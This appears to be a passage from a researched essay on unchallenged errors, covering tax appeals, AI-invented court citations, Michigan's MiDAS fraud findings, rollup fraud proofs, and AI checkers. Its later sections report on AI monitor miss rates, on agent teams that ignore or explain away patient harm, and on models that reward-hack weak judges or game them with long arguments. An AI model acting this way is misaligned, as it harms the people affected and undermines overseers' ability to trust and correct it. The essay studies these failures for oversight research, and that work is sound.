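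| Owner | Tax before appeals | Tax after appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Overvalued, appealed | $3,300 | $3,030 |
| Overvalued, did not appeal | $3,300 | $3,333 |
| Undervalued | $2,700 | $2,727 |

The 400 overvalued owners who did not appeal are now worse off than if nobody had appealed. Suppose also that half of the 500 overvalued owners are white and half are Black, and that 60 white and 40 Black owners win appeals. The two groups paid the same before, but overvalued Black owners now pay $3,285 on average and overvalued white owners $3,261, a $24 difference that comes entirely from who appealed.

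Owners whose houses are undervalued have no reason to report the error, and everyone else has little. If one house is valued $30,000 too low, each of the other 999 owners pays about 30 cents more, and the town still collects its $3 million. An error in the owner's favour is therefore likely to last until the next revaluation, unless the assessor looks for it.

Some owners hire a firm to handle the appeal in return for part of the saving. The owner then doesn't need to know how to appeal and doesn't risk paying for a failed one, but the firm has to make a profit. A third of the first year's saving in the example is $90, which may not cover the firm's costs. With the same percentage error on a house worth ten times as much, the firm's share would be $900. Where firms charge this way, owners of expensive houses will find it easier to get help, even if owners of cheap ones are overcharged more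 relative to what they can afford.

### Opponents who check the citations

A lawyer has to answer the other side's brief, which usually means looking up the cases it cites, so the lawyer is likely to notice if a precedent doesn't exist. Suppose looking up 20 citations takes an hour and costs the client $300. With $50,000 at stake, the hour is worth paying for if it raises the client's chance of winning by at least 0.6 percentage points.

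A party can gain a good deal by finding a fake citation in an opponent's brief. In the spring of 2026, an Oregon appeals court struck a brief that contained fabricated and misrepresented cases and ordered a payment of $8,044, and an Iowa appeals court treated a party's arguments as abandoned because they lacked valid authority. Both decisions are in a public database, kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin, of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI.

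The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the American entries and found 885 by people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

It is not clear how many of these errors opponents found. The database has no column for who found an error, and two systematic searches don't separate opponents' finds from courts'. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 filings by American lawyers that opponents, courts or both had flagged. Thomson Reuters found 22 cases in about a month in which courts or opposing parties had discovered non-existent citations.

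In some court cases, the opposing side catches the AI errors. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a mortgage foreclosure appeal in which the borrower's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. The lender's lawyers noticed the fake cases, which the borrower's side called citation or formatting errors. The borrower's side then cited more, and its appeal papers eventually contained 23.

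The person who filed the brief is in the best position to check it, but has mixed incentives to report any errors they find. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered fake cases before a hearing, did not alert the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. If admitting an error costs $1,000 and being caught costs $5,000, admitting it is cheaper on average only when the chance of being caught is above 20%. Courts seem to understand this. In two 2026 rulings, federal appeals courts wrote that the lawyers would or might have received lighter penalties if they had been open about what happened.

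Judges and arbitrators make the same mistakes, which gives the losing side a reason to check. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitration award that relied on legal authorities that did not exist. In India, a company director's lawyers told the Supreme Court that they could not verify most of the judgments cited in a tribunal's order against the company, and the court asked for a list.

### What the database leaves out

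Charlotin says that the database does not cover all fake citations. An error appears in it only if somebody noticed it, a court thought it worth discussing, and Charlotin or a contributor found the ruling. If an opponent spots a fake and the parties settle the next day, there may be no ruling to record.

The growth in entries could therefore reflect more AI use, more careful opponents or wider coverage. The 885 entries for people representing themselves do not show that they make more errors than lawyers, because their errors may be easier to catch when the other side has a lawyer. Vaquill counted professional sanctions in only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, and many of the others are warnings or orders to explain.

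The entries are also weighted toward errors that are easy to prove. Of the 50 most recent in early May 2026, 42 involved invented material, usually a case that didn't exist. Fifteen involved a real authority that the filing had misrepresented, but only one was listed for misrepresentation alone. A quick search can show that a case doesn't exist, but showing that a brief misstates a real case requires reading the case, and the filer can reply that the point is open to interpretation.

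AI tools probably make many of these subtler errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Such a tool may well cite a real case but misstate its meaning.

### Who pays for the search

Of the three challengers, the patient often has the largest stake but may still do nothing. The lawyer may have no personal stake in the result, but gets paid for reading the brief whether or not it contains an error, which is a way around the verifier's dilemma. If AI-written briefs improve until only one in 1,000 contains a fake case, someone paid only for finding errors would stop reading them, but an opposing lawyer would still have to prepare a reply.

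The skill required also differs. A patient must contest a medical judgement with records that somebody else holds, while a homeowner needs a few sale prices and a lawyer needs a legal database. AI tools that draft appeals may narrow this difference, but they won't give a patient the records or make a doctor willing to sign the letter.

Representatives have their own incentives. A clinic has most reason to appeal denials of treatments it sells, a tax firm to appeal assessments of expensive houses, and a lawyer to appeal for clients who can pay. People who have to act alone therefore often have cases that would earn a professional little, even if the outcome matters a great deal to them.

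Litigation also differs because each side has an adversary. If an AI system invents a precedent that helps one side, the other has a reason to expose it. An insurer likewise has a reason to look for requests it wrongly approved, because it pays for them, but property tax has no opposing party with a similar reason to look for undervalued houses.

Even in court, this protection depends on an opponent taking part. If a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, or both sides want the judge to approve the same settlement, no opposing lawyer is paid to look for mistakes in the papers, so the judge or a clerk has to find them.

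## What can be concluded when nobody challenges?

The lack of an objection is stronger evidence that an output is correct when somebody would have been likely to object to an error. If nobody objects to a legal brief, that is fairly good evidence that the brief is accurate when an opponent has spent a week on the case, but poor evidence when no opponent has taken part.

### Errors that have no challenger

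Some errors are very unlikely to draw a challenge, for different reasons:

- The only person who knows about the error benefits from it. An AI expense checker approves a $180 family dinner as a client meal, and the employee keeps the money.
- The person harmed doesn't know that there was a decision. An AI system chooses who sees an advertisement for a cheap loan and leaves out people who would qualify, so they go on paying more for the loans they have.
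- Many people each lose very little. An AI system that estimates electricity use adds 30 cents to each of a million bills. Together the customers lose $300,000, but none of them would spend ten minutes recovering 30 cents.
- Both parties to a transaction gain, and somebody else loses. An AI program misreads an exhaust test and passes a polluting car. The owner avoids a repair and the garage keeps a customer, while people who live along the road breathe the fumes.
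- Only an expert could see the error. An AI coding tool builds an online shop that takes orders correctly but leaves customers' card details exposed. The shop's owner sees the orders arriving and suspects nothing.

In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, the person's own stake, *G*, is negative for the employee and close to zero for the electricity customer. The burden of checking, *k*, is very high for the shop owner. The borrowers and the people along the road may have a lot to gain from a correction, but they never weigh that gain against the burden.

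A reward might persuade a stranger to check the electricity bills, but it wouldn't help with the loan advertisement unless someone outside the company could find out who the system had left out.

### What silence is worth as evidence

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong, and people never challenge a correct one. If they challenge a tenth of the wrong ones, 450 errors remain among 9,950 unchallenged outputs, an error rate of 4.5%, which is only slightly below the original 5%. If they challenge nine tenths of the wrong ones, 50 errors remain among 9,550 unchallenged outputs, an error rate of 0.5%.

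Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers both cases. The chance that an unchallenged output is wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

where *e* is the error rate, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that people challenge, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they challenge. If people object to wrong and correct outputs equally often, perhaps because appealing is free and they dislike any refusal, the formula gives *e* again. Silence is then no evidence at all.

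An operator usually knows how many challenges succeed but not the error rate *e* or the share of errors that people challenge, *c*. Suppose 50 challenges succeed out of 10,000 outputs. People may have challenged a tenth of 500 errors, leaving about 450 uncorrected, or nine tenths of about 56 errors, leaving about six. The operator can't tell a poor system with passive users from a good one with watchful users by counting successful challenges.

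The lack of a challenge is also better evidence of correctness for some of a system's outputs than for others. Suppose an AI system approves 5,000 insurance claims and denies 5,000, and 5% of each group are wrong. Customers challenge 90% of the wrongful denials and none of the approvals. About 0.5% of the unchallenged denials are then wrong, compared with 5% of the approvals. Of the 275 unchallenged errors, 250 are approvals. If the developer corrects the model using successful challenges, every example will be a wrongful denial, so the model will probably learn to approve more claims, including some that it should deny.

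### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People choose which decisions to appeal, and their choices can change the overturn rate a great deal while the number of errors stays the same. The overturn rate is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often the system is wrong.

Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 requests, 200 of them wrongly, and decide every appeal correctly. One makes appealing easy, so 150 patients with good cases and 150 with bad cases appeal, and its overturn rate is 50%. The other requires a long form, so only 40 patients with good cases and two with bad cases appeal, and its overturn rate is 95%. Judged by overturn rate, the second insurer looks almost twice as bad at deciding requests, although both made 200 mistakes. It is worse at correcting them, since it leaves 160 uncorrected and the first leaves 50.

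Without an assumption about the decisions that nobody appealed, appeal data give only very wide limits on the share of all decisions that would be overturned on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those. If none of the other denials would have been overturned, the share is 0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%. If all of them would have been, it is 9.3% + 88.5% = 97.8%. The gap between the limits always equals the share of decisions that nobody appealed, so better decisions on appeal would not narrow it.

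Assuming that unappealed denials are no more likely to be wrong than appealed ones lowers the upper limit only to 80.7%. The assumption seems reasonable because a patient with a strong case has more to gain from an appeal, but it may be false. Patients appealed nursing-facility denials less often than other denials of care after a hospital stay, even though they won nearly all of the nursing-facility appeals.

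Reviewing a random sample of the unappealed denials would help far more. If 20% of the sample should have been reversed, the estimate for all denials would be 9.3% + 0.885 × 20% = 27%, give or take a few percentage points with a sample of several hundred.

A reversal may reflect missing information rather than an error by the AI system. Suppose the system denies a scan because the file contains no X-ray, the doctor sends the X-ray with the appeal, and the insurer approves the scan. The patient was entitled to the scan all along, but the system may have applied the rule correctly to the file it had. Requesting the missing X-ray might prevent this denial, but a better model wouldn't.

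Some reversals are based on procedure. Michigan's unemployment agency ordered a man named Augustine to repay $1,292 in benefits and to pay $5,168 in fraud penalties, according to a Michigan Court of Appeals ruling (2019). The judge who heard his appeal reversed the agency's findings because the agency had issued a "redetermination" of his eligibility without first making a determination. That reason does not settle whether he was entitled to the money.

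### What Michigan found when it looked again

The same agency later re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings that nobody had appealed, so Michigan offers a rare test of what the lack of an appeal shows. In 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to identify fraud in benefit claims and assess penalties. MiDAS matched records according to set rules and was much simpler than current AI models. Until August 2015, it decided many cases without human involvement.

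In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reported the results of its review of 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had penalised someone for fraud and the person had not appealed.

| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

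About 44,100 of the findings that nobody had appealed, or 70%, were reversed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of those cases and the unappealed findings combined.

The share of people who contested a finding may have been somewhat higher. In 2015 the agency withdrew 8,500 computer-flagged cases awaiting a hearing before a judge and had its own staff look at them instead. Even if all of these were appeals missing from the official count, contested cases would make up less than a fifth of the total.

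FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had reviewed 7,328 of the withdrawn cases and affirmed fraud in 582, or about 8%. So about 92% of the findings failed among people waiting for a hearing, compared with 85% among people who had not appealed a decision made by computer alone. The reviews took place at different times and may have used different standards, but the absence of an appeal was evidently almost no sign that a finding was correct.

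The agency's ordinary appeal statistics would have been misleading. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified its decision in 41% of all the cases they heard, which included many kinds of dispute. An official who took 41% as the maximum error rate for the fraud cases nobody had appealed would have badly underestimated it.

Many of the mistakes came from the way the agency averaged wages. Employers reported each worker's total pay for the quarter, and the agency spread it evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven. The $7,800 total averages to $600 a week, so the person seems to have been working while claiming. In a progress report on the cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) linked such averaging to 72% of reversals.

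A claimant would have known when the job ended and could have shown it with a payslip or a letter from the employer. Also, with $6,460 at stake, as in Augustine's case, an appeal that takes $500 worth of effort is worthwhile once the chance of success reaches about 8%. Rational apathy therefore doesn't explain very well why so few people appealed.

Many people who did not challenge may not have known in time that they needed to. Claimants who sued over the system alleged that its questionnaires went to online accounts they had stopped checking. In another case, which the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) decided, a claimant named Scott missed the appeal deadline, and the agency then began taking her tax refunds and part of her wages. When she protested in 2018, the agency ruled that she was too late. In January 2017, a federal judge approved an agreement that halted collection from people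 with fraud findings from the MiDAS period. Collection could resume only after staff had reviewed a case individually and affirmed it "with new notice to claimant" (Associated Press, 2017). The agency also began rewriting its letters that year.

Others may have thought they had no case. According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Someone who knows they were overpaid may see little point in appealing, even if the fraud penalty is unjustified and four times the overpayment.

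The 85% is only the share of computer-made fraud findings that the agency withdrew, and many of those claimants still owed some money. The agency was reviewing its own work under pressure from lawsuits and politicians, which may have made it more willing to reverse findings. The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher error rate, 93%, for computer-decided cases in January 2017, when the agency had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases in total. The lower final figure suggests that the early cases were not typical. But even if a stricter reviewer had reversed only half as many, more than 22,000 wrong findings would have gone unappealed.

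### Rollups without fraud proofs

With optimistic rollups, it is much less clear what a lack of challenges means. By September 2023, after about two years of operation, Arbitrum had had no fraud proofs, which are challenges that show a posted result to be false. There appear to have been few, if any, since then. In *One Node, Two Roles* (October 2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues still treat it as normal that validators find nothing to challenge and so typically earn nothing for their continuous work. Most of these researchers work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum.

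There are three main explanations for such a record.

| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence: proposers would cheat if they expected to get away with it | A false claim on Arbitrum puts at least 3,600 ETH at risk, or $7.2 million at $2,000 per ETH | Honest proposers would produce the same record without any threat |
| No errors: proposers are honest and their software works | Operators have reputations to protect, and a computation has one correct result | Auditors have found bugs in rollup software |
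| No checking: false claims would go unnoticed | Nobody pays for checks while every claim is correct | Every Arbitrum node checks claims by default |

A short record without fraud proofs is weak evidence about whether proposers are deterred, always honest, or unchecked. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example described earlier, the proposer cheats on about nine claims in 10 million even when the deposit and the checker work as intended. At one claim an hour, that is about one attempt every 126 years, so the chance of no attempt in two years is about 98%. If proposers are always honest, or if nobody checks, the chance of seeing no fraud proof is 100%. These probabilities are so close that, by Bayes' rule, two years without a fraud proof barely change the odds between the three explanations.

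A large fraud on a rollup is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because anyone can recompute old results, and a false result that let someone steal deposits would probably leave users unable to withdraw their money. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) puts the value held by three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at over $30 billion in February 2025, so thieves have had plenty of reason to try. But correct claims pass whether or not anybody is checking, so the safety of past deposits does not prove that validators would catch the next false claim.

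For much of this period, few people were allowed to challenge. Arbitrum opened the role to everyone only in February 2025, with the release of BoLD (The Block, *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation*). The lack of challenges before then partly reflects this restriction.

The challenge process can also be faulty. In 2024 Optimism opened its fraud-proof system to the public, and about two months later security audits found several vulnerabilities in it, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024). *Upgrade Proposal #10*, by OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, explains that the Optimism Foundation responded by letting only a trusted proposer post results until OP Labs had fixed the flaws.

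In January 2026 another audit found three ways a backup proof system for Optimism's software could compute a different result from the real chain. *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026), a post on Optimism's governance forum, reports that no funds were at risk, because no chain that let anyone challenge was yet using the backup as its main system. The developers assume that more bugs exist, and rely on monitoring and on their power to cancel a suspicious dispute. An attacker would need about 300 ETH ($600,000) in bonds to exploit such a flaw and would lose the bonds if they lost the dispute, which should deter attackers who aren't confident of success. But an attacker who had found a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret until the theft, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that there are no flaws.

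To find out whether validators are checking, somebody has to test them when there is no fraud. Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, points out that validators leave little or no trace on the blockchain in normal operation, so a lazy one that stays online looks the same as a diligent one. Testing whether a validator's computer responds doesn't help, because it may respond without having checked anything.

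Lee proposes testing validators at random. After a proposer posts the cryptographic fingerprint of the rollup's current state, a program on the blockchain sometimes picks a validator and asks for the two smaller fingerprints that combine to form it. Only someone who has processed the transactions should know them. A validator who doesn't answer in time loses part of its deposit, and a wrong answer starts a dispute, since either the validator or the proposer must have made a mistake. In Lee's model, testing validators on fewer than 1% of results, with penalties below $1,000, can be enough to keep them all attentive.

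Even then, the number of validators who pass may overstate the number who check independently, because one operator can register many identities and answer for all of them from a single computer. Anchuri and colleagues analyse this problem for schemes that pay nodes to process a rollup's transactions, whether or not they take part in disputes. If the total reward doesn't shrink as more identities register, a stable arrangement with one identity per operator can have at most

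1 + 2 × (cost of an extra identity ÷ cost of running a node)

operators. If an extra identity is cheap, an existing operator can collect more of the reward by adding one than a newcomer can by running another node. On Arbitrum, Anchuri and colleagues estimate that an extra identity costs $0.91 an hour under the default settings of one such scheme, which supports at most two independent operators. Making each identity prove that it knows a record 16 times as long raises the limit to 29. Alternatively, a reward that falls once too many identities have registered could support 30 operators at the original cost.

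## Can AI systems do the challenging?

A cheap enough check removes one of the main reasons people stay silent. In the billing example, checking a bill took $20 of a customer's time and only 2% of bills had a $400 overcharge, so customers did not check. If a language model can read a bill for 10 cents, checking pays whenever more than 0.04% of bills are wrong ($0.10 ÷ $260). Customers could check all 10,000 bills for $1,000 and might find $80,000 of overcharges.

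*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) puts the cost of UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot at about half a cent per question. At that price, someone who could earn $375 for each wrong Polymarket answer would break even if one answer in 75,000 were wrong. But a cheap check is useful only if somebody runs it, it detects errors that the first model missed, and the adjudicator can handle the resulting challenges.

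### Two tests on prediction markets

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked each of five language models to adjudicate 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since settled, using only information available before UMA's decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final result in 232 cases (89.6%). The weakest, a search version of GPT-4o, matched it in 71%.

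These figures measure agreement with UMA, so a model that correctly rejected a manipulated result would lose a point. But a challenger makes money by predicting UMA's ruling. A stranger needs a two-thirds chance of winning to break even, and the better models agreed with UMA well over two-thirds of the time on these cases.

The models were poor at predicting which markets would be disputed. They were given the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had been disputed. The best model classified 57% correctly, and GPT-4o classified 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from unfolding events and conflicting reports, which can't be predicted from the rules. A challenger therefore can't save much effort by checking only markets whose rules look risky, but checks cost only half a cent each, so there is little need to be selective.

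Kota instead had models settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, with no proposed answer to start from. For each question, three models (DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and one from OpenAI) read the same set of up to ten sources and answered yes or no. Each model was right 81% to 82% of the time. A majority vote raised accuracy to 82.9%, and weighting the votes by the models' stated confidence raised it to 83.4%. The majority vote was much more reliable on some questions than on others.

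| What the three models did | Questions | Majority correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with high confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| Agreed with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Disagreed | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

Kota proposes settling only the first group automatically and sending the other 626 questions (52.6%) to people. Twelve confident wrong answers would still get through. High confidence means above the median for these same questions, so the rule might do somewhat worse on new ones. But none of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026, and better ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

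Escalating half of all questions, as Kota's rule does, would be far too much for Polymarket, where people have disputed about 0.2% of answers. The rule would have required over a million human reviews for Polymarket's 2.1 million proposals so far.

A challenger could use the same three models but object only when all of them confidently contradict a proposed answer. Suppose 1% of 10,000 proposals are wrong and the models perform as they did for Kota. They would contradict about 46 of the 100 wrong proposals, but also about 100 of the 9,900 correct ones. Disputing all 146 would lose money, so a person would have to review each one first, as with the cheap AI check described earlier. The reviews would cost about $600 at $4 each, and running the models might cost another $150, while 46 successful challenges would earn more than $17,000.

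So a profitable AI-assisted challenger seems feasible, at least where rewards are this high, though it would still miss more than half of the errors. The calculation also assumes that the models' mistakes are unrelated to the proposer's, which is doubtful if the proposer used a similar model.

### What a monitor passes to a human

When a monitor chooses which outputs to escalate, what the human reviewer sees depends on three rates:

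- *p* is the prevalence, or the share of outputs that are bad.
- *d* is the detection rate, or the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, or the share of good outputs that it flags.

The monitor flags *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all outputs. The share of flagged outputs that are really bad is

*pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

and *p*(1 − *d*) of all outputs are bad and get through.

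Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor in Claude Code, its programming agent, which can run commands on a user's computer. In "auto mode", a second Claude model decides whether to allow the agent's riskier actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first stage that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second stage that reconsiders what the first one blocked.

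Anthropic doesn't say how common dangerous actions are, so suppose they are one in 1,000. The table applies the published rates to 100,000 actions.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 7 | 17 |
| Safe actions blocked | about 8,490 | about 400 |
| Share of blocks that are justified | 1.1% | 17% |

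Even with both stages, about five blocks in six are false alarms, because safe actions are much more common than dangerous ones. If one action in 100 were dangerous, about a third of the blocks would be false alarms.

The false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 real actions, but the miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous ones, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor may well do worse on them.

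People see very few of these blocks. The agent receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 safe actions on average before reaching 20 mistaken blocks.

People reviewing an agent's commands often approve dangerous ones, especially after many requests, which is a good reason to spare their attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands. The research vendor running the study replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after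 50 or more requests.

The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But real users approve 97% of such requests. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so users have little reason to check each one, which is the verifier's dilemma again.

### When both models make the same mistake

Kota's majority vote gave 203 wrong answers, and all three models agreed on 114 of them. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the sources mentioned it, so all three models answered "No". If the models' errors had been unrelated, a majority vote of three models that are each right 82% of the time would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual vote was right 83% of the time.

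Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, 4% of false claims get past both models, but if the correlation is 0.36, 9.8% do.

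Choosing a checker from a different developer, as is commonly suggested, may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family. Both models treated 8.9% of false claims as true in cross-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher in cross-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

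The formula helps explain why the benefit is so small. In the example, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers them to 6.3%. The second model's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than who developed it. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims, and note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

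Choosing models by how differently they behave may work better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to measure how much structure 38 models shared in their answers to ordinary chat prompts. Groups of five models that differed most on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

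The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Adding more judges has limited benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items.

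However, a challenge needs only one dissenter, so a large group of models is more useful than its majority vote suggests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model got the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. If any disagreement triggered a review, almost every error would reach a reviewer, but the reviewer would also have to examine every question that one weak model alone got wrong.

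### Agents that leave problems to each other

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents in teams leave problems to one another. We might have expected them to avoid the volunteer's dilemma, since an agent doesn't give up an evening to make a complaint.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both requirements. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

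With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't discover that it was missing patients. When an agent in a team discovered this, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The gap fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. An AI model labelled these behaviours after being told how each run had turned out, which may have made the connection between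 behaviours and results look stronger than it is.

Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, and by 32 when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program.

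The result was less clear on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic. Still, it seems unwise to assume that one of many agents will object just because all of them can, so one agent needs to have the job of objecting.

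### Rewarding a model for finding errors

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other before a human judge. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to challenge the other. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI agents debating before a judge where a traveller should go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about both places, because the agents have narrowed the disagreement to one point that is easy to settle. An agent can therefore challenge an error even if no person has a reason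 to look for it.

In 2018, using AI systems to challenge AI outputs was mostly theory. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind by training a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In ordinary training, the model's reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the model first criticised the solution and earned the share of votes that went against the solver. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

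Without the critic, the solver learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers for training. The gain at the peak is small, but the accuracy also lasted, which matters when nobody has the true answers needed to tell when to stop training.

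A critic that earns points only by persuading the judge has a reason to attack correct solutions too. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit also stops the critic from properly explaining some real errors. Debate therefore replaces the problem of too few challenges with that of unfounded ones, and relies on the judge to reject them.

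Several other experiments show that a critic's usefulness depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic tasks. The critic helped in three pairs, where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without verifying them. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did better than three other forms of oversight, but all four became less reliable as the AI became stronger relative to its overseer.

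People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

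Rhetoric can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Rewriting one side's arguments, for example to make them longer or add jargon, moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

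Kota also had the three models discuss their answers. Unlike in debate, no model was rewarded for exposing an error. Accuracy was only 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. The data don't really support this explanation. The models changed just 88 answers after reading one another's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so most of the shortfall must have existed before the discussion.

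### When objecting costs almost nothing

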